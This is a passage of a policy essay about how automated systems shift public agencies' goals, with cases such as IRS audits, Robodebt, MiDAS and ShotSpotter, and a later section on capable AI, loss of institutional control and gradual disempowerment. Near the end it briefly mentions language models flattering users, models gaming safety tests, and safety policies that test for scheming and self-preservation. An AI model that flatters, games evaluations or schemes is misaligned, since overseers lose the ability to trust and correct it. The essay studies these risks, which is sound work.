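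An overseer that correctly identifies a problem may still lack the power to fix it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), a report on one man's complaint, argues that agencies must be willing to check automated decisions. It also says that the office can make recommendations and ask an agency how it will respond, which leaves the decision with the agency. Courts can compel a government to act, but they take longer. The South African organisations went to court in July 2023 and won after 18 months, but more than a year and a half later the appeal was still undecided.

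## Whether technology causes the shift

An agency's goals can change after it installs a system without the system having caused the change. Politicians may have wanted the new goal all along, officials may have been drifting towards it for years, or a budget cut may have left the agency little choice. All three explanations fit parts of the tax and welfare cases, so testing them requires facts we would expect if they were true but not if reverse adaptation were. A separate, philosophical objection is that new tools do change people's goals, but that this is a sensible way to choose them.

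### Politicians choose the goal

The political explanation is that elected politicians decide what they want and agencies buy tools to deliver it. If so, the goal should change before the tool arrives, and change again when politicians change their minds, even if the agency keeps the software. Reverse adaptation predicts that the goal will change after the tool arrives and stay changed after the politicians responsible for buying it leave office.

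The history of US audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit mostly supports the political explanation. Republicans had pressed the IRS about wrong payments of the credit since the 1990s, and claimants accounted for 36 per cent of all audits in 2017, according to ProPublica's *Lawmakers to IRS Commissioner Charles Rettig system stacked for the rich*. When researchers and other members of Congress pressed for fewer of these audits in 2023, the IRS roughly halved them but kept the system it used to select them.

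But politicians usually set goals in general terms. Congress wanted fewer wrong payments, but as Elzayn and colleagues pointed out, it never told the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits over other unpaid tax. Similarly, in Robodebt, ministers asked for savings, and data matching determined who would have to pay. Politics therefore explains the direction of a change better than it explains which people the agency pursues.

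### Bureaucracies drifted before they had computers

Raso and Adelmant (2024), in *Bureaucracy*, call bureaucracy "the original machinery of datafication" because it has always organised people around gathering and controlling information. If files and hierarchy alone can displace an institution's goals, offices without automated systems should drift from their goals as much as offices that have them.

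Merton's naturalisation officials and Kerr's insurance clerks show that an office's goals can shift without new technology. Even in an automated office, the cause may be deadline pressure, which could have had the same effect on clerks working with paper files. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) reports that when Indiana moved welfare applications to call centres in 2007, staff who had fallen behind sometimes recommended denying a claim early so that their work would look timely.

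Bureaucratic habit alone doesn't predict that an institution's new goal will match what its tool does well. Officials who were only attached to their rules would defend existing routines, but Britain's benefits department adopted a new routine when data matching made it possible for banks to check claims. If habit were the only cause, the goals of offices with the same staff and rules should shift in the same way whatever software they used. Nobody has compared such offices closely enough to say whether this happens.

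### Budget cuts push agencies towards cheap cases

Black and colleagues note that budget cuts halved the IRS's audit rate for individual returns between 2010 and 2016, from 1 to 0.5 per cent. In 2019 the agency told Congress that mail audits of credit claimants were "the most efficient use of available IRS examination resources". It had done about 380,000 of these audits in 2018, 39 per cent of its total. According to KSL's *IRS admits to auditing poor Americans more often than the rich*, the agency said it had no plan to correct the imbalance and would not have one until Congress restored its funding.

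If money is the cause, an agency should return to difficult cases when its budget recovers, whatever software it has. The IRS offers a rough test. Congress gave it nearly $80bn in 2022 after a decade of cuts, according to the think tank CBPP's *Senate Appropriators Should Reject IRS Cuts That Would Further Weaken Customer Service*. Its examination and collection staff grew from 20,098 to 27,217 during fiscal year 2024, the year it cut credit audits. This fits the budget explanation, although the study of racial disparities and the pressure from Congress came at about the same time.

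Staff numbers then fell to 19,612 by the end of fiscal year 2025. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections* reports that the IRS started 30 per cent fewer audits of individuals that year and 27 per cent fewer of people with incomes above $400,000, although one would expect audits of the rich to fall fastest when staff are lost. But audits of partnerships, a main target of the earlier hiring, fell 76 per cent between 2023 and 2025, according to NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026). Frank Bisignano, the agency's chief executive, told lawmakers that technology was helping it target audits more efficiently. If the agency measures efficiency only on the audits it still does, that could be true even as it gives up on partnerships.

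Budget cuts and reverse adaptation can also work together. A cut makes managers look for cheap work, and their tools determine which work is cheap. Without a database that made credit audits cheap, the IRS might have responded to the same cuts by reducing every kind of audit equally.

### Should goals change when tools improve?

The philosopher John Dewey argued in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) that people cannot sensibly judge an end apart from the means of reaching it. He illustrated this with Charles Lamb's story of villagers who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and then burn down a house whenever they want pork. The villagers value the pork without considering the loss of the house. Someone who finds a cheaper way to cook has a good reason to eat pork more often, and by the same reasoning an agency that gets a better tool has a good reason to reconsider its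 goals.

In Los Angeles County, a predictive tool made a wider purpose possible for homelessness prevention, and the county adopted that purpose openly. Earlier prevention services helped people who asked for help, but the county's Homelessness Prevention Unit uses a statistical model to find people who haven't asked. The model draws on records of people who already use county services. Los Angeles Times' *Preventing homelessness a statistical art to predict and measure the unknown* (2025) reports that among the roughly 47,000 people in the data used to build the model, 24 per cent of those it rated as high risk became homeless, compared with 7 per cent of the whole group. Case managers contact the people the model identifies and offer them support and cash, as California Policy Lab's *The Homelessness Prevention Unit* explains.

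The county is also checking whether the new purpose is worth pursuing. In California Policy Lab's *New Report*, participants were 71 per cent less likely than similar people outside the programme to enter a shelter or have contact with street outreach teams within 18 months. That figure may overstate the programme's effect. Wave Publication's *Los Angeles homelessness prevention program shows mixed results in early study* points out that the study compared 335 people who enrolled with 1,285 who did not, and people who accept help may differ from those who don't. Results from a randomised trial are due in 2027.

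Dewey's view predicts that people who revise a goal can say what they learned and will reconsider if the consequences turn out badly. Officials running Robodebt did neither, and went ahead even after their own test had cast doubt on averaging. Dewey's argument is therefore a good defence of revising goals, but it doesn't justify drift. It also leaves open who should revise them, which matters because officials usually learn what a tool can do long before the legislature responsible for the goal does.

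### Six American welfare systems

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, July 2026) argues that an algorithmic system's purpose is "an institutional outcome, not a technical property". Dedyaev calls a system supportive if the state bears the cost of its errors, for example by helping someone who didn't need it. A controlling system puts that cost on the recipient, for example by stopping the benefits of someone who did nothing wrong.

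| System | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, Michigan | Detect unemployment benefit fraud | Became more controlling, then partly changed back after lawsuits |
| Fraud detection, New York | Detect unemployment benefit fraud | An emergency tool became permanent |
| Medicaid managed care, Illinois | Assign patients to health plans | The law entrenched the system as it spread statewide |
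| Family Screening Tool, Allegheny County | Score risks to children | Barely changed in nine years, despite heavy criticism |
| Foster care, Washington State | Help young people leaving care | Legislators strengthened the support twice |
| Homelessness Prevention Unit, Los Angeles | Find people at risk of homelessness | Remained supportive for four years |

The method is process tracing, which means reconstructing a sequence of events from documents and checking whether each step fits the proposed explanation. Dedyaev used 52 documents and scored each system at two or three dates on six features, including the quality of appeals, the role of human staff and who bore the consequences of errors. The systems in Los Angeles, Allegheny County and Washington predicted risk in similar ways, but people were treated differently under each. This is good evidence that the type of model does not determine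 how it is used.

Dedyaev then asks whether control works like a ratchet, easier to tighten than to loosen. As with Dutch and British fraud control, the pressure arises because savings are easier to count than prevented harm. New York's labour department publicised more than $36bn in "prevented fraud" but could not document the figure in an audit by the state comptroller. Michigan's MiDAS system falsely accused about 40,000 people of fraud, and dealing with the consequences took lawsuits, changes to the law and a $20m settlement.

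The shift towards control doesn't happen everywhere. Washington's legislature passed two laws favouring support within four years, through its ordinary procedure and at fairly low cost. In Los Angeles, the system could not penalise anyone, staff made the decisions, no law tied a person's entitlement to the score, and outsiders were evaluating the results. Dedyaev concludes that drift towards control depends on such design choices, and that a law can protect support as firmly as it can protect control.

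The study also tests whether party control, outsourcing or crises explain the drift. Systems became more controlling under different parties in New York and Michigan, and it made no clear difference whether a contractor or the agency had built them. The test of crises is weaker because it treats the New York and Michigan systems as products of the pandemic, although Michigan introduced MiDAS in 2013.

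The six cases cannot show how common the ratchet is, because Dedyaev alone chose and scored them, and picked each one because it illustrated part of the mechanism. Dedyaev also acknowledges that quiet changes leave fewer documents than scandals do. The contrast between a few months to start MiDAS and nine years to reverse it is exaggerated. By the study's dates, the automated fraud findings ran from 2013 to 2015, so lawsuits and compensation took up much of the later time.

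The study can't separate the effects of technology from those of institutions either, because every agency in it used an algorithm. Its explanation for the ratchet is also close to Winner's argument about measurement. The IRS is outside the study's field of state and county welfare, but it cut its credit audits without a court order, so a large agency can sometimes reverse a shift through ordinary management.

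### Automated systems that served their purpose

Some automated systems make an agency's stated goal easier to achieve. Tax agencies in Denmark and Sweden send many people a return already filled in with figures from employers and banks. They match records much as Robodebt did, but they use the match to help people file correctly. In 2020, Denmark also used existing records to pay benefit recipients automatically. If agencies drift towards whatever is easiest, designers' choices about which tasks to make easier matter a great deal.

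A randomised trial in child protection provides a stronger test. It covered 4,752 referrals in Northampton County in the United States, where supervisors received a risk score along with the usual case records. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports that children at the highest predicted risk received more services and foster placements, with little change for the others, and that later referrals for maltreatment fell. The score appears to have helped supervisors protect children, which was the agency's purpose.

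*Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) found less encouraging results elsewhere. It compared more than a million investigations before and after 121 counties adopted such tools. After adoption, investigators confirmed maltreatment about 1 per cent less often overall. They confirmed it less often among Black and Hispanic children, but more often among high-risk children, who tended to come from families on public assistance. The tools did not reduce repeated maltreatment, although this was one of their stated aims. The effects varied between counties, which suggests that local practice matters as well as the software.

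Governments have also stopped projects before they spread. Texas hired the consulting firm Accenture in 2005 to computerise eligibility decisions for children's health insurance. Wu and Meyer report that the state cancelled the contract in 2007 after a trial in two counties wrongly ended thousands of cases. A theory based only on systems that survived would not account for cancelled projects like this one.

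### Protection from arbitrary officials

The argument so far depends on officials having pursued the stated goal before the computer arrived. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, give reasons to doubt that human discretion is such a good starting point. They draw on the political theorist Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their lives. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could become cruel at any time.

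An official with discretion has a little of the same power. A police officer who decides what counts as "reasonable suspicion" can search one person and let another go, and courts often defer to that judgement. An automated system has no will of its own, so people don't have to flatter it or worry about its mood. If its rules are public, people can also plan their lives around them.

Sparks and Jayaram argue that a general rule fixed in advance is better than an official's decision about one person, even if an automated system carries out the will of whoever designed it. They add that automation fully reduces domination only if the people's representatives or their delegates introduce it, citizens can contest its decisions, and it uses only factors everyone could accept. Robodebt fails at least the first condition, since Cabinet never knowingly approved averaging.

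An experiment in Dakar, Senegal, shows how far discretion can depart from the law. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) randomly assigned 94 neighbourhoods to have officials value properties for tax using either their own judgement or an algorithm. They compared the results with professional valuations of 2,289 properties.

When officials valued properties at their own discretion, owners in the cheapest fifth faced an effective tax rate of 3.8 per cent and those in the most expensive fifth only 1.7 per cent, whereas the tax code implied 4.4 and 8.6 per cent. An algorithm that used no information from the officials raised the rate for the top fifth to 6.6 per cent. The officials seem to have lacked knowledge rather than taken bribes, because they also undervalued expensive properties when they saw only photographs and had nothing to gain. Automation therefore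 moved the work closer to the stated goal, although the algorithm was more likely than the officials to overvalue the cheapest homes.

A separate Senegalese experiment had the opposite result. Tax inspectors chose half of a year's audits and a risk-scoring formula chose the rest. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) found that the formula's audits detected 89 per cent less evasion than the inspectors' and did not reduce corruption. The inspectors were skilled, whereas the property valuers had little information to work with. The valuation algorithm could also be trained on professional valuations, but there was no true measure of evasion for training the audit formula.

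Expertise matters for legitimacy too. Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, argue that agencies hold so much delegated power because they respond "expertly and nimbly" to changing conditions. An agency that hands its judgement to software weakens that justification. Sparks and Jayaram worry that people can complain about an automated decision but can't blame or resent the system that made it. They suspect that being able to blame officials is part of living in a democratic community, but are unsure how much it should count.

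### What would identify the cause

One way to compare agencies with and without a tool is to follow many similar ones that adopted it at different times, in an order unrelated to their priorities. Researchers would record how staff spent their time, what managers rewarded and what legislators knew, both before and after each adoption. They would also need to separate the tool from the budget. Suppose four groups of benefit offices each start by spending 50 per cent of staff time on making sure that people receive what they are owed:

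| Group of offices | Share of time afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No new tool, same budget | 50% | 0 points |
| No new tool, budget cut | 42% | −8 points |
| New tool, same budget | 45% | −5 points |
| New tool and budget cut | 25% | −25 points |

In these invented figures, the cut and the tool would account for 13 points if their effects added up. The other 12 points come from the combination, because the tool gives managers who are short of money a cheap alternative. If the group with both had lost only 8 points, the budget cut alone would explain the loss.

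Indiana came closest to this design in welfare. In 2006 its governor, Mitch Daniels, announced a reform meant to reduce fraud and costs, move people into work and make benefits easier to claim. The state gave IBM a ten-year contract worth $1.3bn and moved about 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees to the company's call centres. The new system reached 59 of 92 counties in three waves between October 2007 and May 2008. Wu and Meyer compared those counties with the rest, leaving out the two most populous. After a year, enrolment had fallen by 15 per cent in food assistance, 24 per cent in cash aid for families and 4 per cent in Medicaid, the health programme.

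The people who lost benefits at renewal tended to be the neediest, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of improving access. But the study measured enrolment, not staff's goals. By early 2009 nearly 283,000 documents had gone missing, and a system that loses documents can reduce enrolment without anyone's goals changing. The reform also combined automation with outsourcing and the loss of personal caseworkers, so the study can't isolate the effect of the software. Indiana stopped the rollout in January 2009 and later brought back face-to-face help, but Medicaid enrolment in the affected counties was still 2 per cent lower four years after the system ended.

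The clearest evidence that a tool can redirect an agency's effort comes from policing. Chicago introduced ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire, in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018. The police treated its alerts as top-priority emergencies, and the resulting dispatches, about 70 a day, took up roughly 75 hours of officers' time. *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2026) found that, with ShotSpotter in place, dispatchers took 22 per cent longer to send officers to emergency calls unrelated to gunfire. Officers took 13 per cent longer to arrive at these calls and were 9 per cent less likely to make an arrest.

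The delays were worse when fewer officers were on duty, as one would expect if a tool and a staff shortage reinforce each other. City leaders had asked for a faster response to gunfire, but there is no sign that they chose a slower response to everything else. The evidence has limits. The city began with its most violent districts and opened new police support centres at about the same time. About 45 per cent of the arrival times were also missing, according to the 2024 draft by Topper and Ferrazares, though the dispatch times were complete.

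Chicago then switched the system off in September 2024, a step few governments take. Over the next six months, police responded an average of 4.2 minutes faster to the most urgent calls not involving gunshots in areas that had had sensors, according to UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*. Response times improved more there than in the rest of the city, according to WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026). City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) disputes that the analysis justified the decision. The analysis compares an autumn and winter with the preceding spring and summer, when violent districts are usually busier. Comparing the same months in different years would be fairer.

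Most of the city council had opposed the removal, and many members still want a replacement. Peter Chico, a councillor and former police officer, told WTTW News that the new figures would not change his mind, and asked, "What about when there are no calls?" His question is fair, because the analysis measured how quickly police answered calls, and residents report only about 12 per cent of gunfire. Researchers cannot say whether the sensors distracted the police from their goal until the city decides how much weight to give unreported shootings relative to emergency calls.

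## What changes as AI becomes more capable

More capable AI could undo some of the harm that earlier systems did and make some of it worse. Agencies simplified rules and preferred easy cases partly because their computers could compare only numbers and registers. Agencies need simple rules less if their software can read letters and weigh a person's circumstances. But that software will also be better at meeting whatever target an agency sets, so officials will have more reason to give it their work, and eventually to ask it what the targets should be.

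### When software can read the file

A language model could reduce the need for rules like the 250-day test in Denmark's guidance on digital-ready legislation. It could read a hospital's letter, compare it with earlier decisions and suggest whether a patient's stay should count as time at home. Drafters would then have less reason to replace wording such as "majority of the year" with a number of days. A language model could also use the written notes that Australia's aged-care algorithm does not use.

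Difficult cases may also become cheaper to audit. In the worked example of returns A and B, the $50 audit by letter brought in $9.50 per dollar and the $1,500 audit of a business brought in $5.33. If software read the business's books and cut the cost of that audit below about $840, it would bring in more per dollar than the letter audit. But if the software also read the replies to letters and halved the cost of the letter audit, the business audit would have to cost less than about $420 to bring in more per dollar. Lower costs therefore lead an agency to turn to harder cases only if those cases get cheaper faster than the easy ones.

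Citizens can use the same tools. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) argues that people who deal with officials through AI can interpret government messages more critically and scrutinise what the government does, though privacy worries may deter some of them. A chatbot could probably have explained to someone with a Robodebt letter how the department had averaged their wages, and helped them write an objection. The department would have found thousands of well-argued objections harder to dismiss than a lack of response.

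It is less clear how an agency would know whether a model had judged well. Two careful caseworkers can disagree about whether a hospital stay counts as time at home, so the agency would have no agreed answer to check the model against. Managers would probably rely on something they can count, such as the share of decisions that claimants appeal, but claimants who are ill or confused are less likely to appeal. The agency could then go on judging its own work as narrowly as before, even if the law kept its exceptions.

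A stronger system can also satisfy a narrow measure while doing more harm to everything else, as the random forest classifier did in the simulated IRS audits. Good results on the measure then encourage an organisation to hand over more work. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at Klarna, a financial technology company whose AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month. The assistant resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with an average of eleven for staff. Klarna cut back on hiring, then found that the service had become much worse, especially in unusual cases, and started recruiting again. A company whose customers can leave has a stronger reason to correct such a mistake than a benefits agency does.

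### An illustration with two goals

A simple numerical model helps separate the effect of capability from the effect of uneven capability. Its numbers are invented and only illustrative.

Suppose a tax agency splits its effort equally between two goals, recovering unpaid tax and encouraging honest filing, so each has a weight of 0.5. Each year managers shift effort towards the goal that the AI system served better. They multiply each weight by how well the system served that goal, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. If the system serves recovery twice as well as honest filing, the weight of recovery after one year is (0.5 × 2) ÷ (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1), or about 0.67.

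| Weight of recovery | Advantage of 2:1 | Advantage of 1.1:1 | Advantage of 2:1, with yearly correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After 1 year | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| After 2 years | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| After 3 years | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| In the long run | Close to 1 | Close to 1 | 0.64 |

Only the ratio between the two scores affects the drift. A system that scores 20 on recovery and 10 on honest filing causes the same drift as one that scores 2 and 1, although it is ten times better at both. If the first system's score on honest filing rises to 18, the drift slows to about the pace in the 1.1:1 column. Because uneven capability drives the drift, an improvement in AI could speed it up or slow it down, depending on which goal the improvement serves.

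In the last column, a legislature moves the weights halfway back to their starting values at the end of each year. Eventually, the weight on recovery rises to about 0.78 before each correction and returns to about 0.64 after it. The legislature never gets back the balance it chose, but the correction stops the drift from growing from year to year. With an advantage of only 1.1:1, the same correction would hold the weight on recovery at about 0.52.

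Real agencies don't follow such a rule exactly. Easy cases run out, which would reduce the system's advantage, and some managers protect a neglected goal because the law requires it or because they care about it. The model also assumes that managers can see how well the system serves both goals. IRS managers could see how much money was recovered but had no comparable figure for honest filing. An unmeasured goal could lose priority even if the software served it well.

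AI is likely to help most with the goals lowest down the chain from citizens to software. Chin and colleagues point out that people can check an operational goal, such as finishing a batch of cases, soon after acting on it. Organisations set strategic goals much less often and may not find out for years whether they were right, so there is less data for training a model to help with them.

### Changing a goal that a system already serves

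The yearly correction works only if somebody can still change the agency's goals. Chin and colleagues treat this ability as part of control, which they define as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals", whose outcome is not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. On this definition, a legislature can lose control even if every piece of software does what its operators told it to do. Much of the discussion of AI safety instead treats loss of control as a failure to restrain the AI itself.

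They list four things that an institution needs:

1. It can set goals and change them.
2. It has a working loop of observing, deciding and acting.
3. It has enough capacity to deal with whatever its surroundings produce.
4. The goals of its parts fit the goals of the whole.

They add that one must always ask who is in control, and at what level. An IRS division could fully control its no-change rate while Congress had lost control of whether audits encourage honest filing. Under this definition, an agency can become more competent as its principal loses more control.

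According to Chin and colleagues, AI can interfere in several ways when an institution tries to change its goals. The institution may have paid so much for a system built around one goal that it hesitates to choose another, or it may be unable to switch the system off. People who have used a system's advice for long enough may defer to it, which is especially risky with strategic goals because it takes so long to discover that one is bad. Institutions can also overreact. A government whose automated border monitoring becomes unreliable might send in its army, which the neighbouring country might mistake for an attack. A software agent may also change goals itself if someone has given it the authority, perhaps by accident.

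The first of these dangers may decline as AI improves. The IRS needed a new model, new training data and a pilot to change how it scored credit returns, but an official can give a general-purpose language model a new goal in a paragraph of English. Chin and colleagues also expect AI to help people change goals by suggesting options they had missed or forecasting trouble early enough to plan for it. But changing a model's instructions won't bring back examiners who have left or end a ten-year contract.

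Deference to AI could get worse as its advice improves. Chin and colleagues describe organisations that take their stated objectives directly from AI-generated plans. The systems that produce these plans typically optimise for what is easy to quantify in the short term, such as revenue growth, lower costs and market share. An organisation's official objectives can then move away from its values "without any single decision being clearly wrong". Because this goal drift occurs when the objectives are written, an auditor who later compared the organisation's work with them would find nothing amiss.

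But the evidence for this is weak. The main example is a company that charges $900 an hour for engineers who help clients build AI analysts and plan how to use AI. The existence of a market for such advice doesn't show that any client's goals changed. Chin and colleagues present their cases as illustrations, and their framework is more useful for deciding where to look for loss of control than for estimating how often it happens.

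### States that need their citizens less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the worry to whole states. It argues that governments serve people both because citizens can vote and because governments depend on them to pay taxes, staff offices and fill the army. The second reason is easy to overlook because no state has ever managed without its people. If AI takes over most of this work, governments could lose much of their interest in what citizens want, even if elections continue and no AI system tries to seize power.

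A historical parallel is the rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. It needs little tax from its citizens, who take less part in politics as a result. It can also share its wealth with the elites and soldiers whose loyalty it needs. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits might be in a similar position, and its automated police would not refuse an order. Its politicians might ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is, leaving them in charge mostly in name.

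In the two-goal illustration, this would weaken the yearly correction, because the citizens who demand it would have less bargaining power. A smaller version of the problem exists inside agencies. Colleen Taylor, the compliance officer who warned her managers about Robodebt, did not stop the scheme, but she left a record that the Royal Commission could use. A fully automated compliance branch would have no officer in her position to warn managers and leave such a record.

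*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an online reply, accepts that AI could concentrate power but doubts that it would disempower everyone. It argues that people who own capital or hold high office would keep their power unless the AI systems were misaligned, meaning they did not reliably act on people's wishes. It also argues that leaving decisions to well-aligned systems could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. Each citizen could have an AI to represent their political interests. Because the danger would develop slowly, people could deal with it as it appeared.

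Matthew Barnett, commenting on the forum version of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, 2025), questioned whether a peaceful loss of relative power would be bad. The aristocracy lost influence through the Industrial Revolution, and few people now regret it. The comparison is partly helpful, but aristocrats lost power to other people, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that it may pass to systems that serve nobody in particular.

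Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues on sociological grounds that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the people who would resist. Hollywood writers, for example, have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to take different paths because their institutions differ. Jedlička cites Winner for the idea that technology develops on its own and overpowers society, although Winner later rejected the naive form of that belief.

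The record of public agencies gives Jedlička some support. The IRS halved its credit audits after researchers published figures on race, and Chicago switched off its gunshot sensors even though most of its council opposed the move. The record gives less support to the idea that people can deal with slow problems as they appear. Slow harm gives people time to respond only if somebody is measuring it. Dutch courts upheld the all-or-nothing rule on childcare allowance until 2019, years after parents began to lose their money.

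Kulveit and colleagues rely on history and on reasoning about incentives, since no state yet gets most of its revenue or staff from AI. But *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) finds that people already feel they have lost control over democratic decisions, even though they appreciate the benefits of AI in public administration. Whether or not the loss is real, that feeling may prompt the resistance that Jedlička expects.

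### AI that proposes policy

An agency's software usually applies a policy that people have chosen. Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, imagine software that finds the policy as well. In their thought experiment, a country broadly agrees that it wants less economic inequality. Officials then make three choices:

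1. They define the goal as a formula, perhaps using the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has everything.
2. They decide what the system may change, such as tax rates, exemptions and credits.
3. They decide which data it may use.

The system uses reinforcement learning, which means it tries out tax policies on the population, observes how people respond and keeps adjusting. It ignores anything that is in neither the formula nor its explicit limits. For example, it would abolish tax relief on donations if doing so slightly reduced the Gini index, however much voters valued their charities.

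Mökander and Schroeder are more concerned about a system that works well than about one that fails. They argue that science can supply the means to an end but cannot determine what the end should be. A system that learns how to change taxpayers' attitudes would in effect choose ends too, because it would have helped form the views of the voters who judge the policy. They also observe that patchy enforcement has always softened the effect of laws, so if a machine enforced every rule exactly, people might discover that they had never liked the rules.

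They see an important benefit in someone having to write the goal down. A minister can praise fairness without defining it, but a formula has to specify whose income counts and how much. Voters could then argue about the formula. That would help at the IRS, where staff had measures of audit results but no established objectives for choosing audits. It would help only if the formula stayed open to debate, though, and a number in a working system can be harder to question than a minister's speech.

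Researchers have tested parts of this idea in simulations. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a language model set tax rates for simulated workers and raised social welfare, as the researchers had defined it, by 93 per cent over a baseline of US tax rates. The researchers also tuned a schedule based on the economist Emmanuel Saez's formulas for the best tax rates, and it raised welfare by 114 per cent. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that a language model's tax system did better than the Saez approach in a different simulation. AI has improved a great deal since these experiments, so today's models could probably find better rates, but the researchers in both cases did not ask a model what social welfare should mean.

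*A Tale of Two Automated States* (Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes the "digital twin" that Barcelona has been building, a computer copy of the city for testing plans. The twin reportedly showed that the city's superblocks, groups of streets with little traffic, hardly reduced air pollution, which was one of the reasons for creating them. That finding is valuable to a council, but residents may also want superblocks for the quiet or for somewhere safe to play, and a twin that models traffic and air would not measure those benefits. If the council dropped the plan because only pollution had a number, without considering the other benefits, its goal would have drifted rather than been deliberately revised.

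Giving an AI system an explicit goal can also keep officials from seeing some options. Bello y Villarino imagines one education policy that would raise the results of both rich and poor pupils by 10 per cent, and another that would raise rich pupils' results by 7 per cent and poor pupils' by 9 per cent. A system told to reduce inequality would never show officials the first policy. Yet every pupil would do better under that policy, and the government could reduce inequality in some other way. He would have the system show both policies and clearly mark which limit the first one breaks.

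He also proposes that officials who reject a recommendation should give fuller reasons than usual, provided the system has predicted reliably for several years under real conditions. Publishing those reasons would help a legislature see what its officials value. But the rule has the same bias as Denmark's explanatory notes, because officials have to defend only one of the two choices. A busy official will usually agree with the system if disagreeing means writing ten pages and agreeing takes one line.

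An adviser can have influence without recommending anything. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how emperors of China's Tang dynasty used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military messages because the civil service was slow. The eunuchs began to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and so which problems he treated as urgent. Software that sorts, summarises and drafts documents for a minister is in a similar position. The minister still signs every decision, but approving a polished draft takes far less time than checking the records behind it.

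### AI that changes what principals want

A principal revises a goal only by knowingly choosing the new one. If AI can talk citizens or legislators into a new goal, their vote for it may not be enough to show that they chose it knowingly.

A 2025 study by Bai and colleagues found that conversations with AI can shift voters' preferences on contested political issues. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites this study and warns that this ability makes it tempting to use AI to influence what citizens conclude instead of helping them reason.

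People may not notice a slower change in their own preferences. Chin and colleagues point out that long exposure to the same information, true or false, can shift people's views. Someone who spends months with AI-generated content may come to want things they would once have rejected, and still feel that these preferences are their own. A legislature would find this hard to detect, since a survey would record the new preferences as accurately as the old ones.

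A change of mind can also be justified, since a minister who asks an AI system to make the case for a new policy may learn something true from the answer. But the minister also needs to hear the case against the policy from a source that doesn't depend on the same system. Legislators may be harder to persuade than voters because they also hear from rival parties, officials and constituents, but a study of voters can't test this.

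Flattery is another danger. Niu cites research showing that language models tend to agree with their users' stated views even when those views are wrong. If a minister believes an agency is doing well, an AI adviser might agree, and the agency's goals could keep drifting without the AI having changed anyone's mind.

Citizens may also have fewer settled views to defend. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* warns that people who let language models form their opinions may end up with less coherent preferences. It also argues that agreement manufactured by persuasion lacks the civic learning that makes people feel bound by what they agreed to. A legislature that consults the public about a goal may mostly get back what a few widely used models tend to write.

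### What the overseers of AI developers measure

The bodies that oversee AI developers can test a model and get a score within hours, but finding out whether the institutions that use the model can still pursue their own goals takes years, and there is no agreed way to do it. Tax and benefits agencies have had the same measurement problem for decades.

Current safety policies mostly concern the model. Chin and colleagues report that Meta's policy covers capabilities such as doing AI research independently and recognising an evaluation, while xAI measures tendencies such as deception and flattery. They also describe a proposal that lists seven warning signs of lost control, including scheming and self-preservation, all of which are properties of an AI system. These tests are sensible, but a model could pass all of them and still help a benefits agency meet a savings target at the expense of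 people entitled to benefits.

Regulators also need quantities that are easy to check. The EU's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Developers can count operations before anyone tests the model. The count is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to train more capable models with less computing. The Act partly allows for this by letting the European Commission change the threshold and designate models on other grounds.

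A test can mislead an overseer if developers train for it. Niu notes that a model trained on human ratings learns to give answers that look good to the raters, such as confident ones, whether or not they are true. Similarly, if a developer trained a model on cases like those in a known safety test, the model's score could rise while its behaviour elsewhere stayed the same. An overseer who saw only the score would think the model had become safer.

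Some evaluators try to measure something closer to real work. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. But these tasks need a clear definition of success, so the estimates provide little evidence about work that is hard to specify, such as deciding what a benefit is for.

Courts can start from harm instead of a test score. Chin and colleagues cite a recent German ruling on Google's AI Overviews, which held that a company is liable for damage caused by new statements its AI generates. But someone has to notice the damage and sue, which is unlikely when an agency gradually neglects one of its goals.

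A count of public failures can mislead a regulator too. Niu compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found fewer publicly recorded AI failures in those with more capable and digitalised governments, after allowing for the size of their AI sectors. Niu suspects that these governments deal with failures internally before the public hears of them. They may also have fewer failures, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. A regulator that took a low count as proof of safety would repeat the mistake of Australia's department, which took unanswered letters as proof of debt.

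None of this shows that an overseer's goals have drifted. Showing drift would require comparing how a body uses its staff and money now with the mandate it started with, and most of these bodies are only a few years old. The evidence so far is thin and consists mostly of what developers and regulators say they test, which shows what they pay attention to but not what they have stopped doing.

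## Ways to keep principals' intentions in force

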